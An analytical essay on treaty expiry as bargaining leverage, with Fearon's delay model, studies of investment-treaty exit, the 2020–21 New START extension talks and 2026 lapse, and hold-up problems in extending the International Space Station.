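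Earlier theorists argued that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because the threat of retaliation then carries more weight. Fearon agrees that concern for the future helps states keep agreements, but in his model it can also make agreements harder to reach. States that will live with the terms for decades gain more from a better deal, so they have more reason to hold out for one.

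In one of his illustrations, the better deal brings 6 units a year more than having no agreement, and the worse deal brings 5 more. If the states discount future benefits by 10 per cent a year, they agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time, even in the slowest outcome the model allows. If they discounted by only 5 per cent, that chance would fall to 39 per cent, and the average wait would double from one year to two.

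Fearon finds the same pattern when cooperation can last only a limited time. The less time there is, the sooner the states agree on average. Suppose the benefits in his example will end after two years whatever happens. Leaving discounting aside, a state that concedes at once gets 5 a year for two years, or 10 in total. If it holds out for a year and then wins, it gets 6 for the one year left. If the benefits last twenty years, conceding at once brings 100, and winning after a year brings 114.

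Members that cannot agree on a twenty-year renewal may find it easier to agree on a two-year one. But if they expect the next renewal to start from the terms they accept now, they have nearly as much reason to hold out as they did over the longer one. If the renewal is too short, members may see little to lose by cheating, so nobody has much reason to negotiate seriously.

In another version of the model, each state knows its own loss from going without an agreement but not the other's. The losses lie between 1 and 2 units a year, and the better deal is worth 1 unit a year more than the worse one. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, Fearon's formula implies that a state losing 1.9 a year would concede after about six months, one losing 1.5 after four years, and one losing 1.1 after seventeen years. The state that loses less gets the better deal, but it must first hold out long enough to show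 that its loss is small.

A government might let a treaty lapse for the same reason, to prove a lapse value that its partners would not take on trust. While the old terms are in force, it loses little by holding out and so proves little. A lapse therefore does not show that the bargaining range was empty, and the members may later sign something they could have signed before the end date. The losses in Fearon's model correspond to what members lose once the treaty has lapsed, and he notes that the model can also describe renegotiation after a damaging break in cooperation has begun.

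The model's main weakness is that it allows only two deals, whereas real negotiators can usually compromise between them. In standard models where negotiators can offer any split and know each other's costs, they agree at once. When they do not know each other's costs, theory gives no single answer, and a longer future may or may not lengthen delays. Fearon defends the simplification by observing that a government may need to win over several ministries and interest groups before it can make a new offer. His result is best taken as a reason why some valuable, long-lasting agreements take years to negotiate, not as a prediction that they all will.

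### Exit as leverage in investment treaties

Researchers have studied how states use exit on a larger scale in bilateral investment treaties, though most of this evidence concerns denunciation rather than expiry. Many of these treaties let foreign investors take the host state to international arbitration, and a government that has faced several such claims may want to change the treaty or leave it.

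*Constraints and Incentives in the Investment Regime* (Huikuri 2022) examines when the weaker party acts on this wish. The study covers 2,623 treaties between 1962 and 2019. It identifies which party was probably weaker at signing, mainly by comparing the parties' investment abroad, and then tracks how the gap between their economies changed. Huikuri reasons that a growing economy gives a state better alternatives to the treaty and so makes its threat to leave more credible.

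The results fit this reasoning, although the effects are small. South Africa's economy had gained on Germany's between 1995, when the two countries signed their treaty, and 2014, when South Africa ended it. After a change of that size, each additional investor claim against the weaker state adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimated yearly chance that the treaty ends or changes. Where the gap had widened slightly, as between South Korea and Bangladesh, another claim made no detectable difference. Claims alone explain little. Argentina had faced 62 claims, more than any other state, but had ended none of its investment treaties and renegotiated only one.

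Huikuri examined denunciation and renegotiation separately and found that investor claims combined with a narrowing economic gap predicted only denunciation. Successful renegotiation was more likely when the party that had been stronger from the start faced claims itself, had a growing economy or had a capable bureaucracy. Better alternatives seem to have helped weaker states leave, but there is little sign that they helped those states win new terms.

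That may be because a partner that likes an investment treaty can usually keep it by refusing to renegotiate, so the weaker state must accept the old terms or leave. A partner facing a lapse cannot keep the old terms by refusing to renegotiate, so the weaker state might get more from its alternatives than these results suggest. The size of an economy is also only a rough guide to how well a state would do without a particular treaty.

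Huikuri (2021), in *Withdrawing from International Regimes*, interviewed policymakers in Ecuador and Indonesia and found that they weighed their alternatives when deciding what to do about their treaties. A state with good alternatives could leave, demand new terms, or leave intending to negotiate again later. Its choice depended partly on how much the two countries valued each other as partners.

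Wu's *Strategized Exit* (2024) focuses on states that leave treaties in order to negotiate. When a state denounces a treaty, the sunset clause keeps protecting existing investments but does not cover new investors from the partner country. Wu argues that this gives the partner a reason to offer better terms in a new treaty. Indonesia, for example, ended its treaty with Singapore in 2016, and the two countries signed another in 2018, while the old treaty's ten-year sunset clause was still running.

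Wu tested the argument on 473 treaties, 160 of which one party had ended unilaterally. Treaties with longer sunset clauses were more likely to end this way. Wu takes this as evidence of leverage, reasoning that a longer clause threatens a longer disruption of investment between the two countries. But new investors remain without protection until the governments sign another treaty, however long the sunset clause lasts. Treaties with long clauses may also be stricter in other ways, which would give host states more reason to leave. Wu further argues that governments use this tactic most when their economies are growing slowly, but the estimates are not statistically significant.

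Some governments have used expiry for the same purpose. According to Wu, Indonesia let some of its treaties run out so that it could renegotiate them. Letting a treaty expire is less risky for a government than denouncing it, which can worry foreign investors and offend the other state. The partner also learns less from it, because a government that denounces a treaty has shown that it will accept those risks, while one that is waiting for the end date could still change its mind and renew.

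## New START: the 2021 extension and the 2026 expiry

The United States and Russia extended New START in February 2021, two days before it was due to expire, and let it lapse five years later. Before the 2021 deadline, the Trump administration openly used the treaty's possible expiry to demand more from Russia, and Russia offered part of what the administration wanted. Before the 2026 deadline, Russia offered to keep the treaty's limits for another year, but the United States did not take up the offer.

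### What the treaty limited and how long it could last

Article II of New START limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 missile launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. Each bomber counted as one warhead. Each side could inspect the other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which the US Defense Department believed Russia had up to 2,000.

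The treaty's ten-year term began on 5 February 2011. Article XIV allowed an extension of up to five years. If either side asked for one, both had to consider it, but neither had to agree. The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Reluctant to Prolong New START on Washington's Terms* points out that the American president could agree to an extension without going back to the Senate, where a new treaty needs a two-thirds majority. In Russia, an extension needed parliament's approval.

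The two governments used the full five-year extension allowed by Article XIV in diplomatic notes exchanged on 26 January 2021, which moved the treaty's expiry to 5 February 2026 (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2021). The article does not expressly rule out a second extension, but on the more natural reading the treaty could not legally be extended again. The five-year maximum would have little purpose if the parties could extend the treaty repeatedly, and the Jamestown Foundation describes the extension as "onetime".

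The United States and Russia could still have amended the treaty to make it last longer. But under Article XV, an amendment takes effect in the same way as the treaty itself, so the American president would have needed the Senate's consent. The only quick way to keep the limits after February 2026 was for each government to promise to observe them without a treaty.

### The bargaining of 2020

The table shows how the two sides' terms changed as the first deadline approached.

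| Date | Washington's terms | Moscow's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Until summer 2020 | China must join three-way talks at once | Five-year extension without conditions |
| August–September | A framework covering all warheads, with stronger verification and room for China later | Five years preferred, a shorter extension possible |
| 16 October | One-year extension with a freeze on all warheads | At least one year, without conditions |
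| 20 October | The same, with verification of the freeze | One year with a freeze, without verification |
| 30 November | One year with a verified freeze | Five years without conditions |
| 26 January 2021 | Five years without conditions | Accepts |

China refused to join the talks, and in August the Trump administration stopped insisting that it join immediately. Reif and Bugos (2020), in *U.S. Modifies Arms Control Aims with Russia*, report that Washington now wanted a politically binding framework with Russia as an interim step. Russia could agree to this by itself, whereas it could not bring China into the talks by itself.

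Marshall Billingslea, the American envoy for arms control, told Kommersant in September 2020 that Russia should accept the American terms before the November election. He warned that "the price of admission" would go up once Trump had won again (RFE/RL, 2020). He thought the treaty restricted the United States more than Russia, and said that if it expired, the United States would immediately start putting more warheads on its missiles and bombers. The Arms Control Association's *Time Running Out* quotes him as saying that Washington would be "extremely happy" to continue without the limits.

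Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, replied in an interview that Russia would not accept the American terms even for a five-year extension, according to TASS's *Russian deputy foreign minister says extending New START for less than five*. Sputnik (2020) quotes him as adding that it made no difference whether the two sides failed to agree now or shortly after the treaty expired.

The two governments' behaviour in October suggests that both had exaggerated their lapse values. On 16 October Putin proposed extending the treaty for at least a year without conditions. Trump's national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, called this a "non-starter" the same day. Interfax's *Russia agrees to mutually freeze number of nuclear warheads with U.S* reports that four days later the Russian Foreign Ministry offered to freeze the number of warheads on both sides for the year of the extension,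 provided Washington asked for nothing more. Russia had previously resisted such a freeze. Washington had moved from insisting on Chinese participation to offering a short extension.

The two sides still disagreed about verification and had not agreed on what counted as a warhead. *New START in Limbo Ahead of U.S. Election* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) describes an American plan under which both sides would declare all their warheads, including those in storage, and eventually allow monitors outside the factories that produced them. The United States did not need the monitors immediately, but wanted Russia to agree to technical talks about them. Ryabkov said that Russia had already made two concessions, the shorter extension and the freeze, and that the Americans should now drop their demand for monitoring. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said that American inspectors had sat outside Russian military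 plants in the 1990s and that Russia would not go back to that system.

### What the threat of lapse had won

By late October 2020, Russia had offered to freeze all its warheads, including the types that New START left out. This is the clearest sign that the threat of the treaty lapsing changed Russia's position, though Russia may have made the offer to look reasonable or because it never expected to have to carry it out. Reif and Bugos note that the failure to reach a deal raised doubts about whether either government had wanted one.

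The freeze would also have had limited practical value, because it would have lasted a year and the United States could not have checked it properly without declarations or inspections. It might have mattered more as a precedent, since Russia would have accepted for the first time that a limit should cover every kind of warhead. Billingslea tried to set that precedent without a signed agreement. In November he called the American proposal the minimum for all future deals with Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fate of New START Hinges on Biden*.

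Washington could not turn the offer into an agreement, partly because of the calendar. Americans voted on 3 November, the next president would take office on 20 January, and the treaty would expire on 5 February. Joe Biden had promised to extend the treaty if he won. Russia could therefore reject Trump's terms in October without necessarily losing the treaty, because Biden might have 16 days to extend it on terms Russia liked better.

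A simple example shows how much this weakened Trump's threat. Suppose Russia valued an unconditional extension at 10, Trump's October terms at 4 and lapse at 0. Suppose it also believed Billingslea's warning and expected a deal worth only 2 from a re-elected Trump. If it thought either candidate was equally likely to win, it could expect 6 from waiting, compared with 4 from accepting Trump's terms. Waiting would be better as long as Biden's chance of winning was above 25 per cent, or above 40 per cent if Russia expected a re-elected Trump to let the treaty lapse.

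Once Biden had won, Russia had much less to fear from waiting. Stephen Biegun, the US deputy secretary of state, said on 9 November that Russia was "certainly making a calculation" about whether to settle now or see if a better offer came after 20 January. He called waiting a gamble, though perhaps less of one than two weeks earlier. Reif and Bugos (2020), in *New START Deal to Wait for Biden*, also quote Lavrov as saying that Russia would "wait until the dust settles". By the end of November, Ryabkov was again asking for a five-year extension without conditions.

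If the treaty had expired on 5 January instead, Trump would still have been in office, and Russia would have had to accept his terms or let the treaty lapse. His successor would have taken office too late to extend it under Article XIV. Founders who set an end date cannot know who will be in office when it comes, but they can avoid setting it shortly after a member's election.

Biden offered a five-year extension with "no strings attached", in the words of Defense Daily, and Russia agreed within a week of his inauguration. The extension took effect on 3 February. Billingslea had argued in November that a simple extension would waste Putin's agreement to an overall warhead limit. Several arms control experts replied that Russia had never formally agreed to one, and that the two sides could not settle the details in the time left. Biden had also said publicly that he wanted the treaty to continue,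 so Russia would have had little reason to believe him if he had repeated Trump's threat to let it lapse over an unverified one-year freeze.

Some of Biden's advisers favoured an extension of only one or two years. A nearer deadline would have kept some of the pressure that had moved Russia in October, and a shorter extension might have left part of the five years for later use. But a one-year extension would have expired in February 2022, the month Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the two governments might well have failed to agree on another. Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said the United States would use the five years to seek limits on all of Russia's nuclear weapons and to reduce the dangers from China's. It achieved neither, but the longer extension kept the treaty's limits legally in force during the first four years of the war.

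### Negotiating before an election

Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018), in *Reelection and Renegotiation*, offer another explanation of why an election might prevent a deal. In their model, a foreign government offers concessions to a home government in return for taking part in a joint project. After an election in the home country, either side may propose new terms. If the other side refuses, the terms agreed before the election stand, and the newly elected government must decide whether to continue the project on those terms.

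A government that dislikes the project can more credibly threaten to abandon it, so voters may want a hostile government to bargain for them while the foreign government still has much to give. Once the foreign government has made a generous offer, voters have more to lose from a breakdown and turn towards a friendlier party that will protect the deal. A hostile government that wins good terms can therefore damage its own chances of re-election.

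In the model, such a government signs only if the project brings the two governments an immediate joint gain and the election is not too close. A friendly government may sign shortly before an election even when the project brings a short-term joint loss, because generous terms help it stay in office.

The Trump administration had criticised New START for years, so it resembles the model's hostile government, and Russia resembles the foreign government. The model predicts that the two would not sign in October 2020, and they did not. But this prediction depends on voters choosing a party partly for how it would handle the agreement, and New START probably decided few votes. The administration was also trying to reach a deal before election day, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Disagree on Prospect for Arms Control Deal*. Officials would have had a reason to delay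 if they had thought a good deal would cost Trump votes.

The simpler version of the model, in which the talks do not affect how people vote, may fit better. In that version, the two governments sign before an election only if the project brings them an immediate joint gain, whoever they expect to win. New START would remain in force until February anyway, so an extension agreed in October would have brought almost no immediate gain, and Russia gave up very little by waiting for the result.

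Buisseret and Bernhardt's assumption that old terms carry over also helps explain why Russia might have hesitated to concede a freeze. If Russia had signed one with Trump, the next administration could have used it as the starting point for its own talks. Billingslea said openly that he intended this. The one-year limit on Russia's offer would have reduced that risk, because the freeze would have ended unless Russia agreed to renew it.

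### From suspension to lapse

On 21 February 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in New START. Putin argued that Russia and the United States had signed earlier arms treaties in a climate of trust that no longer existed, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). Article XIV allowed withdrawal but did not mention suspension. Withdrawal would have freed the United States from the limits too. By suspending instead, Russia could refuse inspections without formally ending the treaty.

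Inspections had already stopped by then. Outlook India reports that the pandemic halted them in 2020 and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further in 2022. Each country had to rely largely on its own intelligence to judge whether the other was keeping to the limits. The suspension made inspections less likely to resume before the treaty expired.

On 22 September 2025, Putin proposed that both sides keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty ended, while they negotiated a replacement. This required only matching political promises, so it would have avoided a vote in the US Senate. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports Moscow's claim that Washington never replied, but in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the association's director, Daryl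 Kimball, writes that Trump turned the offer down and made no attempt to negotiate a follow-on treaty before the expiry. The administration described the treaty as obsolete because it left out China, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that would include China.

New START lapsed on 5 February 2026. American and Russian officials held talks in Abu Dhabi around then, and the press reported an informal understanding to keep observing the treaty's limits. According to DeCamp, US officials denied that any such agreement existed.

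In 2020, Washington eventually asked for something Russia could give, and the two sides then argued over the details. Before the 2026 deadline, Washington's main public demand was that China participate, which Russia could not deliver. Russia offered to keep the limits the United States had wanted to preserve five years earlier, but the new American administration valued them less.

### The first ten months without a treaty

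A lapse in arms control can be brief. The 1991 treaty that New START replaced expired in December 2009, and the two governments signed New START four months later. They had already been negotiating the new treaty for months when the old one expired, whereas they had no such talks under way when New START expired in 2026.

In August, six months after the expiry, Kommersant reported that there was still no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. On 28 September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said talks should have begun "yesterday" because a replacement would take a long time to negotiate. On 20 October, according to Vesti (2026), Ryabkov said Russian and American officials met only occasionally, on the margins of larger international meetings.

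Trump hoped to make progress at a three-way meeting with Xi Jinping and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Their joint declaration has two sentences on nuclear weapons (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). One repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The other promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration contains no numerical limits, inspections or timetable for talks. Putin acknowledged afterwards that it did not set ambitious goals and said that nobody would be forced to comply with it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

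Trump did not rule out mutual inspections of the three countries' arsenals as part of a future agreement, according to Vedomosti (2026). But the next day Ryabkov told Interfax he saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either between Russia and the United States or among all three countries. He thought the declaration could become a starting point. He also repeated that Russia would not discuss nuclear risks separately from everything else that affects the strategic balance, including new military technology. In December, Kimball wrote that there were still no negotiations of either kind.

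China's signature on the declaration is a small gain for Washington, which had wanted China involved from the start. Kimball points out that China, Russia and the United States have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France in a formal process since 2010, without tangible results on arms control. In 2022 the same five governments issued a statement that went further on disarmament than the one from Shenzhen. Ryabkov said that, as far as he understood, China's position had not changed. Russia has gained no more than the United States. It has not obtained the one-year commitment it proposed or American agreement to its demand that future talks include Britain and France.

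One reason may be that the lapse has so far done little harm to either side. DeCamp reports that by late September 2026 there was no sign that either had deployed extra warheads or launchers. Each side therefore still had much of what the treaty had provided, because its rival's deployed forces stayed at roughly the old level. In Fearon's model, the losses that the two sides bear show which of them would give way first. Neither side bears such losses as long as neither expands its forces.

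This restraint could end without warning. With no inspections or treaty limits, each government has to watch the other through satellites and other intelligence, which may be slow to detect warheads added to existing missiles. A government that suspects it has missed such additions may add warheads too.

### Why Russia's offer was not enough

Washington may have preferred no limits while China was building up its arsenal. RTVE cites estimates that China's stockpile grew from between 100 and 200 warheads in 2006 to more than 600 in 2026. Trump could have kept the limits on Russia for a year just by accepting the same limits for the United States, but he did not.

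If the administration wanted to escape the limits so it could build up quickly, however, some expansion should have followed. Billingslea had said in 2020 that the United States would add warheads at once. The lack of any visible increase makes an urgent wish for more warheads a less likely motive, although ten months is a short time in nuclear planning and a government may value the right to expand later even without immediate plans to do so.

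The administration said it wanted a better treaty that included China. If it really would accept nothing less, no Russian offer could have saved the agreement, and the two parties had no bargaining range. A wider agreement might still have suited all three countries, but Russia could not sign on China's behalf.

Washington's demand that China take part blocked a deal only while Washington insisted on it. In 2020 the two sides came closer only after Washington stopped requiring China to join at once and asked Russia for a freeze instead. Russia might have offered something else in place of China's participation, such as a verified limit on its shorter-range warheads, but Washington does not appear to have proposed a comparable substitute before the 2026 expiry.

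The threat of lapse might also have been aimed at China. Under New START, China could build up its forces while its two larger rivals stayed under fixed limits, so it had good reason to want the treaty to continue. In November 2020 a senior Chinese official, Fu Cong, urged Washington to accept Russia's call for an unconditional extension. But China could benefit from the treaty without giving anything up, and it evidently preferred losing that benefit to accepting limits on its much smaller arsenal. When asked whether China would join talks if the United States and Russia agreed to reduce their arsenals, Fu said that American agreement was a "big 'if'".

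Russia has answered the US demand to include China with a demand to include Britain and France. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that both governments resist wider talks for much the same reason as China, because their arsenals are comparatively small. The United States has more influence over its allies than Russia has over China, but it cannot commit them to a treaty either. If each side makes its agreement depend on countries outside the talks, both can claim to want a deal while asking for something the other cannot provide.

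A different explanation is that when Russia suspended the treaty, it had already obtained part of what it could expect to gain if the treaty lapsed, since American inspectors no longer visited its bases. The numerical limits still applied to the United States. Putin's offer would have continued this arrangement for another year, keeping the part of the treaty that Russia still observed and giving Washington less than the treaty had originally promised.

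This account would explain why Russia wanted to keep the limits and the United States saw little value in them. But Russia had given something up too, because its inspectors had lost access to American bases. And American officials objected mostly to China's absence, as they had in 2020, before the suspension.

The three explanations lead to different predictions about offers that neither Russia nor China has publicly made.

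| If the main obstacle was | Russia offers the old limits with full inspections | China agrees to limits of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Washington's preference for no limits | Washington refuses | Washington raises other objections |
| China's absence | Washington refuses | Washington negotiates |
| The missing inspections | Washington accepts | Washington still asks for inspections |

Internal American records from autumn 2025 could also help show whether the administration would have accepted a one-year arrangement in exchange for Russian concessions. It probably would have if officials discussed which concessions might make the arrangement worthwhile, but probably not if they discussed only how to deploy more weapons once the treaty had expired.

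So far, the public evidence best supports the explanation that China's absence was the main obstacle. American officials complained about that absence under both Trump administrations, and Trump himself raised nuclear weapons at the first three-way summit. But a government that wanted no limits could make the same complaint, knowing that China would refuse. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests a way to test the explanation. It cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China is unlikely to exceed New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loads every launcher it has. China could therefore promise to stay below 700 without changing its plans. If China made that promise and Washington still declined to join, it would be hard to maintain that China was the reason.

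## The International Space Station: extension among partners that need each other's equipment

The International Space Station's end date, now late 2030, depends on how long each partner has separately decided to keep its part of the station running, not on a treaty term like New START's. The United States and Russia each supply equipment the other needs, so either could do the other great harm by stopping, but would also harm itself.

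### What actually runs out

The partners are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European countries acting through the European Space Agency. They signed the governing agreement on 29 January 1998. The English text in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie* (1998), part of the Dutch government's treaty series, has no end date. Under Article 24 the partners meet every three years to review their cooperation, but they do not have to renew the agreement.

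Leaving is easier than it was under New START. Article 28 lets any partner withdraw at any time on one year's written notice, without giving a reason. The partners must try to agree on the terms of the withdrawal, but the departing partner can leave even if they fail.

A partner's contribution depends on its budget. Article 10 makes each partner responsible for keeping its own equipment working, while Article 15 makes its financial obligations subject to "the availability of appropriated funds". If a government has approved operations only until 2028, it remains a party to the agreement in 2029 but may contribute nothing. The station can therefore last only until the American or the Russian approval expires, whichever comes first.

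This puts the station between the two bargaining models described earlier. The agreement continues by default, so a threat to withdraw should affect the bargaining only if the partner would do better outside the agreement. But each government's approval ends on a set date unless that government renews it, so the other partners have to ask for more years, much as they would under a fixed-term treaty.

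### Why neither side can run it alone

NASA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) with the Russian Space Agency, the predecessor of Roscosmos, lists what each side agreed to supply. American solar panels were to be the main source of electricity, averaging 75 kilowatts. Russia was to supply the Service Module, whose engines keep the station pointing the right way and push it back up as it loses height. It was also to send Progress cargo ships, which carry fuel and can help push the station up, and keep a Soyuz capsule docked as a lifeboat. Russia also agreed to supply a power platform but never launched it, and the Russian half of the station draws power from the American panels.

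The station relies on Russian capabilities for propulsion, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024). American cargo ships have reduced this dependence a little but have not taken over the Russian segment's work. A Cygnus raised the station's orbit in 2022, and a Dragon did so in 2024. At least one American and one Russian must be aboard at all times to operate the two segments, according to SpacePolicyOnline.com's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030*.

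Economists call the resulting danger hold-up, in which one partner demands better terms from another whose past investment is worth little if cooperation ends. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian illustrated it in 1978 with a printer who installs a press to serve one publisher. The publisher pays $5,500 a day, which just covers the cost of buying and running the press. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can therefore demand a discount of almost $2,000 a day, and the printer does better to accept than to lose the contract. A printer who foresees this may never install the press.

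NASA had spent about $118 billion on the station by 2022, but Russia's leverage depended on how much more the station was worth to NASA with Russian help than without it, not on the amount spent. Russia was similarly exposed, because its modules needed American electricity and it could not bring them home or sell them to anyone else. When both sides are this exposed, either can threaten the other, but carrying out the threat destroys much of its own investment.

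Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that ownership affects who can hold up whom. No contract covers every situation, and the owner of an asset decides how to use it in the situations left open. Ownership protects the owner's investment but leaves the other party more exposed, which gives that party less reason to invest.

Each partner in the space station owns the equipment it supplied, but the station agreement has a special withdrawal rule for Canada, which built the robotic arm that assembled and maintains the station. If Canada leaves, Article 28 requires it to ensure that the United States can keep using the Canadian equipment, and to hand over any drawings, software and spare parts the United States requests. The two governments must negotiate a withdrawal agreement, and if that agreement transfers the equipment, the United States must pay adequate compensation. Canada therefore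 cannot gain much by threatening to disable the arm.

The agreement has no similar rule for Russia. If Russia withdrew, the Americans would have no right to the Service Module, and the partners would have to negotiate its use during the year of notice. To prevent hold-up, founders could apply the Canadian rule to every member, and the founders of a joint AI lab would face the same choice. But a large partner may refuse to join on those terms because it would be giving up its main protection against being pushed aside.

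### Buying seats from Russia

The United States became much more dependent on Russia in July 2011, when it retired the space shuttle. For the next nine years, American astronauts could reach the station only in Soyuz capsules.

The price of a seat rose steeply. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019) reports that NASA paid about $3.9 billion for 70 seats on flights between 2006 and 2020. Prices ranged from $21.3 million to $86 million per seat. The average was $55.4 million over the whole period, but $79.7 million for the 12 seats that NASA used or ordered for flights after 2017.

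NASA had planned to stop buying seats well before then. It was paying Boeing and SpaceX to develop capsules that it originally expected to use in 2015. But from 2011 to 2013 the programme received only 38 per cent of the money NASA had requested, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program* (2016), and technical problems later caused further delays. NASA had to extend its contract with Roscosmos through 2018, paying $490 million for six more seats.

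Hold-up probably explains part of the price increase, because Roscosmos was the only supplier and NASA could not leave its half of the station without a crew. Inflation and higher Russian costs may explain some of the rest, but the audits do not separate these causes. In 2017 NASA also bought five Soyuz seats for $74.7 million each from Boeing, which had obtained them by settling a dispute with the Russian manufacturer. The second seller made little difference to the price, perhaps because both sellers knew that NASA had no other way to get astronauts into orbit.

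A replacement for Soyuz can lower the price Russia is able to charge NASA. Suppose, using invented figures, that a Soyuz seat is worth $130 million to NASA and costs Russia $30 million to provide. If NASA has no alternative and the two sides split the gain equally, the price is $80 million. Now suppose NASA can fly the same astronaut on SpaceX's Crew Dragon for $55 million, the Inspector General's estimate as reported in Space.com's *Here's How Much NASA Is Paying Per Seat on SpaceX's Crew Dragon*. A Soyuz seat now saves NASA at most $55 million, so an equal split gives a price of $42.5 million. Even if NASA had to break off the talks before it could turn to Crew Dragon, Russia could not charge more than $55 million. The estimate for Boeing's Starliner was about $90 million. If that were NASA's only alternative, an equal split would give a Soyuz price of $60 million, but the price would stay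 at $80 million if NASA had to break off the talks first.

A replacement has this effect only when it is ready, or nearly ready. A Soyuz took three years to build, so NASA had to order seats before it knew whether its own capsules would be late. Roscosmos also expected to lose business, so it planned fewer Soyuz flights from January 2020. As a result, NASA expected the crew on its side of the station to fall from three people to one that spring, and officials warned that no Soyuz seats would be available if the American capsules were not flying by October. A partner that builds a replacement can briefly be worse off if the old supplier cuts back before the replacement is working.

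Replacing one partner can also give leverage to the new supplier. NASA agreed to pay Boeing $287.2 million more than the fixed prices in its contract, to guard against a gap in flights and keep the company as a second supplier. The NASA Office of Inspector General judged $187 million of this unnecessary. By 2019, NASA had awarded $8.5 billion for the American capsules, more than twice what it had spent on Soyuz seats since 2006. Cheaper seats alone could not have justified that cost, but NASA also wanted to create an American industry for flying people into orbit.

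NASA had been paying Russia around $80 million a seat to carry its astronauts. Russia lost that business after Crew Dragon began carrying astronauts in 2020, and in 2022 NASA and Roscosmos agreed to carry each other's crew members without payment.

The United States still has reason to want access to Soyuz. It relies on SpaceX alone for crew flights, since Starliner's next flights remain uncertain, and it would need Russian seats again if Crew Dragon were grounded. Crew Dragon removed Russia's leverage over transport but did not replace Russian propulsion, so the two halves of the station still depend on each other.

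### Five partners, two end dates

NASA first planned to retire the station in 2015. Congress extended its life to 2020 and then to 2024. The table shows what each partner decided about operating it after 2024.

| Partner | Agreed end date | When it decided |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2030 | President Biden announced it in 2021; Congress put it into law in 2022 |
| Europe | 2030 | 2022 |
| Japan | 2030 | 2022 |
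| Canada | 2030 | 2023 |
| Russia | 2028, then 2030 | 2023, then July 2026 |

Before Russia agreed to extend to 2028, its officials repeatedly threatened to leave. In June 2021 Dmitry Rogozin, then the head of Roscosmos, said Russia might leave in 2025 unless the United States lifted sanctions on two Russian space organisations. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 brought further sanctions, he asked publicly who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if Washington blocked cooperation. His successor, Yuri Borisov, told Vladimir Putin that July that Russia had decided to leave "after 2024", without saying when.

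The threats did not work. The United States kept its sanctions and added more, and Russia never gave the year's notice that Article 28 requires. In 2023 the Russian government approved operations until 2028. The United States could not easily manage without Russian engines, as Rogozin had said, but Russia had no other station to go to. Leaving would have ended its own human spaceflight programme for years, apart from any short flights in a Soyuz.

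The planned Russian Orbital Station would give Russia an alternative. In 2021 Roscosmos hoped to launch the first module in 2025. A schedule approved in 2024 moved the launch to 2027, and by April 2026 the date was 2028. According to TASS, Roscosmos's new head, Dmitry Bakanov, stressed that Russia should align the end of the International Space Station with the start of its own. Each delay lowered Russia's lapse value, because it lengthened the time that Russian cosmonauts might have no station to use.

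### Whether the shorter commitment won anything

From 2023 to 2026 Russia was the only partner that had not agreed to operate the station until 2030. NASA had expected Roscosmos to accept its plan for closing the station by the summer of 2023, but the two were still negotiating a year later. As late as August 2025, Bakanov said that he and NASA had agreed to operate the station until 2028 and to work on bringing it down by 2030, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

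Such a delay could be a bargaining tactic. Russia had let the others commit first, and NASA could not be sure of closing the station safely without Russian help. The original plan was for three Progress ships to steer the station into an empty part of the Pacific. In 2024 NASA gave SpaceX an $843 million contract for a vehicle for the final descent, but the revised plan still requires Russian engines to control the station until then, including two Progress ships, according to SpaceNews.

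Another, more ordinary explanation is that Roscosmos makes its commitments four years at a time, which would account for a step from 2024 to 2028. In 2024 the NASA Office of Inspector General expected the next Russian decision in 2026, in line with earlier extensions, and Russia made it that year. NASA and Boeing had likewise been certifying the structure of the American half in four-year steps, and in 2024 their certificate also ran only to 2028.

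If Russia had used its earlier date to win concessions, we would expect the United States to have granted something in July 2026 that it had previously refused. Bakanov announced the extension after meeting NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan. NASA confirmed his account and said the two had also discussed the station's air leaks, according to SpacePolicyOnline.com. Isaacman said they had talked about technical standards that both countries could use on their future stations, and the Russian government said the two sides had worked out a joint programme for ending flights in late 2030, according to The Moscow Times.

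| Subject | What is known | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Seat swaps | Continue to 2030 without payment | Both, as they had since 2022 |
| Technical exchange and standards for future stations | Plans and talks, with no published terms | Both, perhaps Russia more |
| Coordination between satellites | NASA asked and Roscosmos agreed | Both, through fewer collisions |
| Closing the station | Joint programme for late 2030 | Both, after NASA had sought Russia's agreement for three years |
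| Air leaks | Discussed, with no published solution | Unclear |

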